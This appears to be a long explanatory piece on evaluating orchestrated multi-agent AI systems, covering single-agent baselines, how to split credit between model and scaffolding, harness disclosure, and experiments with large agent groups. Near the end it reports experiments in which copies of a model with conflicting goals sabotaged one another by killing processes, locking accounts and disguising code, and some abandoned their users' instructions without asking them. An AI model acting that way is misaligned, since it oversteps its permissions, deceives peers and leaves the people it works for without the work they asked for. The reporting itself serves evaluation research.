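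They count two systems as tied when the systems' 95% intervals overlap. This is a generous definition, because intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison on the same questions would find a clear difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 tokens, for example, the chain and the debate both scored 66.0% on FRAMES and the single agent scored 60.0%. It is therefore safer to conclude that the single agent is usually as good than that it is never worse.

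Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ the full context that a single agent sees, and $M$ the messages that a group passes on after reading $C$. The messages contain nothing about the answer that wasn't already in the context, so

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect single agent could always write the same messages itself and then answer as the group would, so it can't do worse.

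The argument has two limits that matter for orchestrated systems. First, it assumes that the agents add no new information, but sub-agents with a search tool retrieve pages that the single agent may never have opened. Second, it assumes the best possible use of the context, but real models overlook details in long or cluttered text. Tran and Kiela write the context that a model uses effectively as $\tilde C$. Since $I(Y;\tilde C)$ is not guaranteed to be larger than $I(Y;M)$, short, well-chosen messages can be more useful than a long context that the model uses poorly.

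Adding orchestration to an existing agent can also fail to help. *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) describes a tool-using system that got 29 of 53 tasks right on the easiest level of GAIA. A later version with more planning and recovery steps got 27 right. Logged program errors rose from 62 to 141, mentions of tool failures from 170 to 282, and the estimated cost from $197 to $232.

The drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Six tasks went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the change had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 75% of the time. Each version also had only one full run, and the two runs used different random seeds. The rise in errors and cost is larger, but it comes from the same two runs.

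Small trials had looked more promising. After further fixes, the system answered 12 of 20 randomly sampled tasks correctly (60%), then 11 in the next sample. A later full run with stricter controls and a fixed search provider reached 30 of 53. Mittal says this run cost substantially more, but its published estimate is $186, less than the original's $197, and the two estimates may not cover the same things. The experiment shows that a builder can add and pay for orchestration without measurable benefit, but it compares versions of one system, so it can't show whether a single agent would beat a group.

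### Where delegation earns its cost

Anthropic's own advice is now more cautious than the 90.2% figure suggests. *Building multi-agent systems* reports that some teams spent months on elaborate groups of agents, then found that a better prompt for a single agent gave equivalent results. It recommends starting with one agent and names three situations in which several agents consistently do better.

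The first case is when one part of a job fills the context with text that the other parts don't need. A customer-support agent that looks up an order may receive more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history while diagnosing a technical fault. A sub-agent can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. This is Tran and Kiela's exception in practice.

Multiple agents can also help with parallel search over a large space, as in the board members example. Anthropic describes the benefit as thoroughness more than speed, and says that groups often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more work. The 90% reduction in research time that it reported in 2025 measured the effect of running searches in parallel instead of one after another within the Research system, so it doesn't show that a group is faster than a single agent. An evaluator who wants to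 claim a speed advantage has to time both on the same tasks.

The third situation is specialisation. An agent with 20 or more tools often picks the wrong one, and separate agents with a few tools each may choose better. Anthropic suggests first trying a tool that lets the model search for other tools when it needs them, before splitting the work among agents. This can cut token use by up to 85%. Kim and colleagues also found that groups of agents gained little or nothing on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, which suggests that many tools don't necessarily call for many agents.

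How the orchestrator divides the work matters in all three situations. Anthropic tried a group with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the sub-agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends keeping work together when it needs the same context, so that the agent that writes a software feature also writes its tests. Separate agents can research the Asian and European markets because neither needs the other's context. A verifier that only runs tests also works well as a separate agent, since it doesn't need the history of how the code was written.

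If a group produces better results than a single agent but costs more, the choice depends on the value of the job. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* advises developers to reserve large numbers of sub-agents for work that justifies the cost. One measure is the extra cost per additional success. If a single agent costs $1 per job and succeeds 60% of the time, and a group costs $4 and succeeds 75% of the time, each additional success costs $3/0.15 = $20. That may be worth paying for a legal search but not for a restaurant recommendation.

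The result can also change with the base model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that scaffolding contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone, which become outdated as the model improves. For example, sub-agents used to keep the context from getting crowded become less useful as models get better at condensing their own history. Evaluators should therefore rerun the single-agent baseline whenever the base model changes. This takes little preparation because the tasks and the grader already exist.

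## Separating the base model's contribution from the scaffolding's

A 75% benchmark score doesn't show how much of a system's performance comes from its base model and how much from its scaffolding. To measure the model's contribution, an evaluator has to change the model as well as the scaffolding. Comparing the system with a single agent changes only the scaffolding, because both run on the same model.

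### Two models under two scaffoldings

A single score can't be divided, because the model and the scaffolding produce it together. A model without scaffolding can't open a web page, and most scaffolding does nothing useful without a model. An evaluator can only assign credit for differences between scores, and this takes at least four of them:

| | Scaffolding X | Scaffolding Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 |
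| Model B | 55 | 75 |

Suppose a team moves from model A with scaffolding X to model B with scaffolding Y and gains 35 points. If it changes the model first, the new model adds 15 points and the new scaffolding adds 20. If it changes the scaffolding first, the new scaffolding adds 10 points and the new model adds 25. Both breakdowns are consistent with the scores of the same four systems, so neither order is more correct. Averaging over the two orders attributes 20 points to the model and 15 to the scaffolding. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

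The order matters because B benefits more from scaffolding Y than A does. The interaction contrast measures the difference:

$$(75-55)-(50-40)=10.$$

Averaging splits these 10 points equally between the model and the scaffolding. This is a convention, since they belong to the pairing.

For larger grids, researchers usually report shares of variance. They write the score of model $m$ under scaffolding $s$ in run $r$ as

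$$y_{msr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_s+\gamma_{ms}+\varepsilon_{msr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies from it, and $\beta_s$ is the same for the scaffolding. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is what the pairing adds or subtracts beyond those two effects, and $\varepsilon_{msr}$ is the chance variation between runs. In the example, $\mu$ is 55, the model effects are ±10, the scaffolding effects are ±7.5, and the interaction effects are ±2.5. Their squares are 100, 56.25 and 6.25, so the model accounts for about 62% of the variance, the scaffolding for 35% and the interaction for 4%.

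Squaring makes small effects look even smaller. The interaction's 4% share corresponds to a contrast of 10 points, as much as model A gains from the better scaffolding. The interaction is also harder to measure than the average difference between the models. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 3 points, that difference has a standard error of 3 points, but the interaction contrast has one of 6. A 10-point interaction could then easily be due to chance, so the evaluator needs repeated runs of every combination.

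### A grid of 25 combinations

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used this design with five open-weight models and five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each of the 25 model-harness pairs attempted each of 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in total. The tasks covered clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and handling hospital paperwork in a browser. All models ran on the same serving software, and each model had the same context window size in all five harnesses. Each task had a one-hour limit. Each harness kept its own prompts, tool formats, and rules for retrying and stopping.

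On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On the patient histories, which were too long for a single context window, the harness accounted for 25% alone and 40% together with the interaction. On the data-processing tasks, where the systems rarely succeeded, differences between runs accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

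The interaction share is probably too high, because an average of three runs still contains some chance variation. The interaction has $(5-1)(5-1)=16$ degrees of freedom and the repeated runs have $25\times(3-1)=50$, so noise should add about 16/50 of the run-to-run share to the interaction, or nearly 6 of its 12 percentage points. After the same correction to the harness share, the harness and the interaction together account for about 17% of the variance, down from the reported quarter.

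Some interactions between model and harness were still large. In the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 26% of runs with Claude Code but in at most 3% with any other harness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 32% to 47% of runs with each of the five harnesses. An evaluator who tested only with Codex would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B could not do these tasks.

The harnesses differed mainly in how often a run ended with an answer. On the calculations and patient histories, answer rates for the same model differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. Reporting the answer rate next to the score therefore helps show whether a harness improved the answers or just helped the model finish.

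Wang and colleagues built their own harness and switched off one mechanism at a time to find out which ones matter. Without summaries of older history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of context in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Removing the planning tool reduced GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 18% to about zero but didn't change Qwen's. So the effect of a mechanism can depend on the base model.

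### When the scaffolding makes the decisions

A model's contribution also depends on which decisions the scaffolding leaves to it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, from ComtradeBench, a benchmark their own group built. The agent downloads trade records from an unreliable data service, removes the duplicates and the totals, and submits the rest. In the original version, fixed code did nearly all of this. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

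The scoring program was also at fault, because it checked the form of a submission and not whether the records were correct. It gave a set of invented records a score of 0.987, the same as the correct set. To separate the two faults, the researchers tested seven models with both versions of the scaffolding and scored every run both ways.

With the original scaffolding, all seven models submitted identical data, so they tied under either scorer. When the models had to make the decisions themselves, their scores against the true records ranged from 0 to 1. The original scorer still gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for submissions that were entirely wrong. Each combination had only five runs, all on one task, but the identical submissions are strong evidence that the original scaffolding hid the differences between the models.

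Leaving everything to the model is also a problem, because the score then depends on routine tasks such as writing files as well as on judgement. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the scaffolding wrote the final file, but submitted an empty set when it had to write out the records itself.

If fixed code starts five sub-agents and divides the request by a set rule, an evaluation can't distinguish a base model that plans delegation well from one that plans it badly. Before crediting a score to the base model, an evaluator should therefore record whether the model or the scaffolding makes each decision, including how many sub-agents to start, what to put in their briefs and when to stop.

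Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also ran three models on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks, using the four scaffoldings that come with the benchmark. GPT-4o succeeded on 66.7% of the tasks with one scaffolding and 40.0% with another. But they ran each combination only once per task. When they repeated one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffolding, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% because two tasks changed from failure to success. This increase is half the biggest difference between scaffoldings for the same model.

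None of the tested differences between scaffoldings was statistically significant. The results are somewhat consistent, though, because all three models scored lowest with ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The finding that the gap between Sonnet and the smaller model Haiku tripled under one scaffolding is much weaker, since the gap grew only from one task to three.

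### Why the shares disagree

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, reach the opposite conclusion to the τ-bench comparison. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B under two scaffoldings in eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs in total. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffolding.

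The 41.4% reflects the model's reasoning ability alone and leaves out any contribution from its knowledge. The researchers used separate test questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. They then used these estimates, along with the scaffolding, the domain and the scope of the task, to predict success. Because they estimated reasoning ability separately for each domain, the 41.4% may also include some differences between domains.

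Scaffolding's small share is not surprising, because both scaffoldings were simple loops around one agent. The models varied much more, from a GPT-4o release of August 2024 to a Claude release of September 2025. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffolding alone can't repair the agents' poor scientific reasoning. This conclusion has some further support, since inserting steps from an earlier successful run helped on the most demanding tasks only when those steps nearly completed the job. But they did not test delegation or a separate verifier, so their results can't rule out that these would help.

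Another study, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found that the scaffolding affected scores far more than the model did. It tested three models chosen because they were close together on a coding leaderboard (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) on 100 software-repair tasks. The three harnesses ranged from a minimal one without retries to one that checked every step and could return to an earlier state, with two runs per combination. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance from changing the harness was 7.8 times the variance from changing the model.

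These are the results of the four studies. The second row for the τ-bench comparison and the row for the software-repair grid are calculated from the published scores:

| Study | Models × scaffoldings | What the shares divide | Model | Scaffolding | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | Average score of each run | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 × 2 | Explained variance in success | 41.4% (reasoning only) | 1.5% | – |
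| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | 3 × 4 | Results on single tasks | 0.8% | 2.9% | – |
| The same scores | 3 × 4 | Average score of each combination | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | Average score of each combination | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The two τ-bench rows come from the same data. Results on single tasks vary mostly because some tasks are harder than others, so the model and the scaffolding explain little of that variation. Averaging over the tasks removes the variation due to difficulty, and the scaffolding's share of what remains rises from 2.9% to 70%. Readers therefore need to know whether a share refers to single-task results or to averages before they can interpret it.

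The shares also depend on which models and scaffoldings the researchers chose. In the two-by-two example, suppose the evaluator replaces model B with a model that scores 42 with X and 54 with Y, much closer to A's scores. The model's share drops from 62% to 7%, and the scaffolding's rises from 35% to 92%, although neither scaffolding has changed. In Wang and colleagues' data on the patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when they included all five models, but 1.45 times as much when they included only three.

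The four studies can therefore all be right about the combinations of models and scaffoldings they tested. None of the shares they attribute to the model describes how much models matter in general, so an evaluator who needs a share for a particular decision has to measure it with the models and scaffoldings under consideration.

### What a leaderboard can rank

Most models on leaderboards have run under only a few scaffoldings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies what conclusions such incomplete data can support. It analyses 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. Its method comes from educational testing, where researchers ask whether pupils would keep their ranking with different questions or examiners.

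On the nine Holistic Agent Leaderboard benchmarks, rankings of complete systems had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 means no noise. Rankings of the models alone, on the same benchmarks, had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. Model rankings are less reliable because a model that suits one scaffolding makes a better system there but may lose that advantage with another scaffolding.

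With a very large number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' lasting differences, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance of the model-scaffolding interaction, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffoldings. If the two variances are equal, two scaffoldings limit the reliability to 0.67 and four limit it to 0.80, however many tasks the evaluator adds. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

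The estimates are rough because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffoldings. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings from two scaffoldings would agree. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). That interval is too wide to show how serious the problem is on that benchmark. Testing more scaffoldings would make it much narrower, while adding tasks would have little effect.

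Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks also helps when the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. A team that has already chosen its scaffolding doesn't need this. It can compare complete systems on its own kind of task and count the interaction between model and scaffolding as part of each system's performance.

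### One change of harness on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a single change of scaffolding can affect a model's score. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

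Keeping Astra's reasoning affected its score more than the reasoning effort setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the two scores differ in both model and scaffolding. Switching from Sol to Astra within the Standard harness accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between them, and then changing Astra's harness accounts for the other 37.

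Averaging over both orders requires the fourth score, Sol with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a hint of its value. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. If the tripling in the title also applied to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23%, and averaging would attribute about 66 points to the model and about 26 to the scaffolding. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's harness may differ from ARC Prize's adapter.

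The Standard harness tests how well a model plays when it has to rely on its own notes, while the adapter is closer to how a developer using OpenAI's service might run it. Neither shows the model's "true" ability, but readers need to know which one produced a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph without mentioning a harness.

### Should developers have to disclose the scaffolding?

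Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score submitted to a benchmark come with a Harness Card. The card would describe the environment and budgets, the tools, how the harness builds and shortens the context, its retry rules, what it logs, how it checks the work, and which actions need permission. To compare models, an evaluator would either use one disclosed harness for all of them or vary the harness and report how much the model and the harness each contribute. The smallest acceptable experiment would be a two-by-two grid of models and harnesses.

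One objection is that better models will soon manage their own context and recover from their mistakes. The proposal answers that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code's harness instead of removing them. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support this, since even a very strong model gained 37 points from a different harness. But the better harness mainly stopped discarding the model's own reasoning, rather than adding planning rules or checks that the model lacked.

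It might also be simpler to evaluate every model with the same harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as one valid method but note that a standard harness suits some models better than others. For example, GPT-OSS-120B would have completed none of the browser tasks with a standard harness based on Codex.

The proposal cites six reversals in the software-repair grid, out of nine possible comparisons between two models under two harnesses, as evidence that interactions are large enough to change rankings. This evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce 4.5 reversals on average if the three models were equally good. WarpGrep, a sub-agent that searches code, is a more interesting case for orchestrated systems. Adding it to otherwise identical scaffolding raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and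 Claude Opus 4.6. But a gain of that size can reverse the order only if the two models already score close together.

Anyone who uses a system's score to rank models needs to know what changed besides the model. The most basic objection to separating the model's contribution from the scaffolding's is that users only ever buy the two together, so dividing the credit is artificial. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this objection for people choosing a finished product.

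Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than any of these, because companies compete on their scaffolding and may refuse to publish their prompts. A card also can't stop a developer from trying ten harnesses and submitting the best result, a limitation noted in the proposal. Disclosure is still worth requiring, since it takes little work compared with running an agent benchmark and lets readers see when two scores aren't comparable. For a system that delegates, the card should also list the model version in each role, the delegation rules and the limit on sub-agents.

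### Changing the model in one role at a time

In a system built from a single base model, replacing the model changes the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the verifier at once. The model effect in a grid therefore combines the effects of better planning, searching and checking. None of the four studies separates these effects. An evaluator can separate them by replacing the model in one role at a time while keeping the scaffolding fixed.

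With three roles and two models, there are eight combinations. Suppose they give these success rates:

| Orchestrator | Sub-agents | Verifier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 50% |
| B | A | A | 58% |
| A | B | A | 54% |
| A | A | B | 56% |
| B | B | A | 68% |
| B | A | B | 63% |
| A | B | B | 58% |
| B | B | B | 72% |

Replacing model A with model B in one role at a time gains 8 points for the orchestrator, 4 for the sub-agents and 6 for the verifier. These gains sum to 18, but replacing all three gains 22, because the gain from upgrading one role can depend on which model fills another. Upgrading the sub-agents adds 4 points when model A writes their briefs but 10 when model B does, perhaps because better searching helps little when the sub-agents are told to look for the wrong thing. Averaged over all six orders in which the roles can be replaced, the orchestrator accounts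 for about 11 of the 22 points, the sub-agents about 6 and the verifier about 5.

Mixing models also introduces effects that neither single-model system has. The new orchestrator may write briefs in a style that the old sub-agents follow badly, or expect their reports in another format. Wang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between models and a harness. The harness required models to use a special command to call any tool they had found, but the models called the tools by name, so the harness rejected the calls. On the calculation tasks, this happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs and tripled its token use.

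Mixing can also help for reasons that have nothing to do with which model is better. When B checks A's work, it may catch more errors because it is a better checker or because it has different blind spots. To tell these apart, the evaluator has each model check both models' work:

| | A checks | B checks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in A's work | 40% | 65% |
| Errors caught in B's work | 55% | 50% |

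In this hypothetical example, B's catch rate is 10 points higher than A's on average, and a different model's catch rate is 15 points higher than that of the model that did the work. Replacing A with B as the verifier in a system built on A therefore raises the catch rate by 25 points, but only 10 of those come from B's greater skill. If the team then moves the whole system to B, the verifier is no longer a different model, and the catch rate falls to 50%. The comparison is fair only if the errors in both sets of work are equally hard to catch.

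A team that will always use the same model in every role needs to test only the first and last rows of the eight-row table. The other six are worth testing if the team is considering a stronger model for one role or wants to know where an upgrade helped.

### Scaffolding built around one model

Separating the model's contribution from the scaffolding's makes less sense when one was designed for the other. Suppose one team has spent months adjusting scaffolding X to model A, and another has spent months adjusting scaffolding Y to model B. Each model might score 60 with its own scaffolding and 50 with the other's. Both models have the same average score, and so do both scaffoldings, so the interaction accounts for all of the variance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which the software company LangChain tuned scaffolding around one model and got a lower score when it used another.

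The comparison is fairer if each team has the same time and compute to adapt its scaffolding to each model, and the adapted systems are then tested on new tasks. This compares two ways of building scaffolding instead of two finished products, and it doesn't penalise a model merely because nobody had written prompts for it.

Training a model to delegate makes the boundary between model and scaffolding even less clear. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that hand-written roles would give way to models trained to start and coordinate copies of themselves. One example is Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm, which, according to the Kimi Team, divides work without predefined roles or hand-written workflows. Anthropic's early Research system had delegation rules in its prompts, where an evaluator could edit them, whereas much of K2.5's skill at delegating is in the orchestrator's weights.

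An evaluator can put another model into Agent Swarm's scaffolding, but that model has not had K2.5's training, so a low score may only reflect unfamiliarity. Testing K2.5 outside its swarm is no fairer, because it was trained partly to direct one. The model's share therefore depends on whether learned delegation counts as part of the model or the scaffolding, and evaluators can't settle that with more runs.

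Even if nobody can say how much of the score comes from the scaffolding, an evaluator can still compare complete systems on the same tasks and budget. Switching off the ability to start sub-agents shows what delegation adds for this particular model. The evaluator can also measure the effect of changing the limit on sub-agents or removing the verifier.

The Prompt Engineering Guide, a teaching site, explains that K2.5's training treated the sub-agents' actions as part of the environment, so the sub-agents may be easier to replace than the orchestrator. Changing only the sub-agents' model would show how much the result depends on them, though an orchestrator trained with one kind of sub-agent may use another badly.

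To isolate the effect of delegation training, the developer would have to run the same scaffolding with the model before and after that training. A third version, given the same amount of other training instead, would show whether any gain came from learning to delegate or just from more training. Outside evaluators can make this comparison only if the developer releases all three versions.

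## Testing large groups of agents over long runs

Most experiments described so far used a few agents on one short task. Some products now start hundreds of agents, and some failures appear only when many agents work at once or keep working for hours.

### What a small test misses

Contention for a shared resource can go unnoticed until demand passes a threshold. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a single chance to submit it to one of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. Every agent received the same correct evidence that A had recovered from a failure. All nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in every trial, so A processed six jobs and B processed none, although eight could have finished. When only six jobs were waiting, the copies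 again all chose A, and every job finished. A test with six agents would therefore not have revealed that this behaviour wastes a quarter of the capacity when there are nine.

The number of conflicting edits grows with the number of pairs of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and eighty form 3,160. If any two agents have a 0.1% chance of making incompatible changes in a run, independently of the other pairs, a group of ten has a conflict in about 4% of runs and a group of eighty in about 96%.

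Agents' changes can conflict even when each agent edits its own files. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of code changes that agents had in progress at the same time. In 47.3% of the textual conflicts, the two agents had edited no file in common, probably because a branch can also carry changes inherited from elsewhere. The sample was stratified, so the share in ordinary work may differ.

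Conventions among agents take time to form. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of language models developed shared conventions and collective biases, and a minority could shift the whole group. In another experiment, groups became trapped in states that went against their members' preferences. Experience doesn't always correct such patterns. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that had all received the same warning kept crowding one road even though they had repeated chances to profit by switching.

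The length of a run can also change which system looks better. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared a single agent with an orchestrator and up to 20 sub-agents on three hard programming tasks, for up to 20 hours of agent time. At equal cost, the orchestrated group overtook the single agent only late in the run, and not at all when its code broke. Such a run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average, compared with under $20 for a run that ended when the agent chose to stop. This expense is why the long comparison covers only three tasks and why evidence about long runs is generally scarce.

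### Forty-five agents looking for vulnerabilities

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) contains the widest set of experiments on large groups. Most of these experiments had no orchestrator. The agents were peers and could organise themselves only by communicating or by watching what the others did.

In the first experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them received the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code.

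With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). Much of the apparent advantage of coordination came from a wider search area. The group could search everywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories. Roughly half of the group's findings lay outside those directories. Without them, the group found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this basis.

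Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary because they had only 12 findings in common. Those 12 are a small share of the group's 266 findings but more than half of the independent agents' findings. Running both methods would have added nine vulnerabilities to the group's total.

This was also an easy case for a large group, because an agent that misses a vulnerability doesn't spoil another agent's work.

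### Building a game with 10 to 80 agents

Software that many agents write together is harder, because one agent's code depends on another's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, and submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version.

The researchers measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and how much code they shared. For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's score is the average over its files, weighted by how much of each file it wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another scores

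$$\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.2\times0.8}{0.9+0.2}\approx0.23.$$

The five models behaved in three different ways:

| Model | Merged work | Code sharing by the median agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Low, and falling steeply as the group grew | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | High | Very low, because agents kept to their own files |
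| Sonnet 5 | High | Higher than in the other newer models |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, and both left most of them open. The Opus 4.8 agents mostly avoided each other, but an evaluator who looked only at the merge rate would conclude that they had learned to coordinate. Avoidance may be good enough for a job that divides cleanly. Neither the number of pull requests nor the merge rate tracked the quality of the games, because all of them were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human player could follow.

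Anthropic tried three prompts: one told the agents to form teams, one prescribed the teams, and one made a single agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. This is weak evidence about orchestration, though, because the chief executive got its authority only from a prompt, while an orchestrator starts and briefs its own sub-agents.

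### Identical choices at the same moment

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer or a self-hosting compiler. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to each other.

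The tendency that produces duplicate names, a minor problem, can also disable a shared service. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to ask more often once the others did. Anthropic doesn't report how typical this run was, so we can't tell from it how often to expect such failures.

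Ezaki and colleagues' experiment shows the mechanism more precisely, using models from three developers. If nine agents choose independently and each picks server A with probability $p$, the expected number of finished jobs peaks at 7.40, when $p$ is about 0.74. None of the five models finished that many after the agents learned that A was working. Four sent nearly every valid request to A and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose the smaller server and finished 4.9.

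The researchers then added a random number to each prompt without telling the agents to use it. The nine agents in a group received either the same number or nine different numbers, and the full set of prompts was identical in both conditions. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, groups with a common number finished an average of 5.1 of the eight jobs, and groups with different numbers finished 7.3. Yet the agents chose A almost equally often, in 160 of 216 decisions with a common number and 158 with different numbers. Scoring the agents one by one would therefore not have revealed the difference in jobs finished.

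Different numbers also helped Gemini, but they had no effect on Haiku and almost none on GPT-6 Luna. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents were competing didn't reliably spread their choices either. Information can even lead a group to make the same choice. In a version where both servers worked throughout, 16 copies of Luna were shown the previous round's traffic, and all of them went to A. The ten whose jobs A rejected then all went to B, and the eight that still remained all returned to A. The copies finished sooner when they weren't shown the traffic.

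A builder should therefore test any remedy on the model that will run the system. If the agents start simultaneously in production, the evaluator should start them that way too, because staggered starts would hide the problem.

### Group decisions and incompatible goals

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of cases with Claude Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

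If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time. The weaker models did about as well as this or worse, even though their groups held all the information they needed.

More trust between agents would help in this test but hurt in another, where an agent had to rely on four scripted informants. One of them sometimes lied, and the agent could detect the lies only by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An evaluator who changes a prompt to make agents trust each other more should run both kinds of test.

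One experiment gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each had to move the same Python program on a shared server to a different programming language, and the copies started with no information about one another. The experiment ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model tested. Copies of every model came to treat the others as saboteurs and sabotaged them in turn. They stopped each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code.

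Mythos 5 ended the conflict with a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some Mythos episodes that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and later restored their access. In several others, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions without asking those users. At most one of the three instructions could succeed, so the final state of the server is weak evidence of whether the agents behaved well. The evaluator has to score the agents' steps and decide beforehand whether an agent should have stopped and asked a person.

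### What carries over to an orchestrated system

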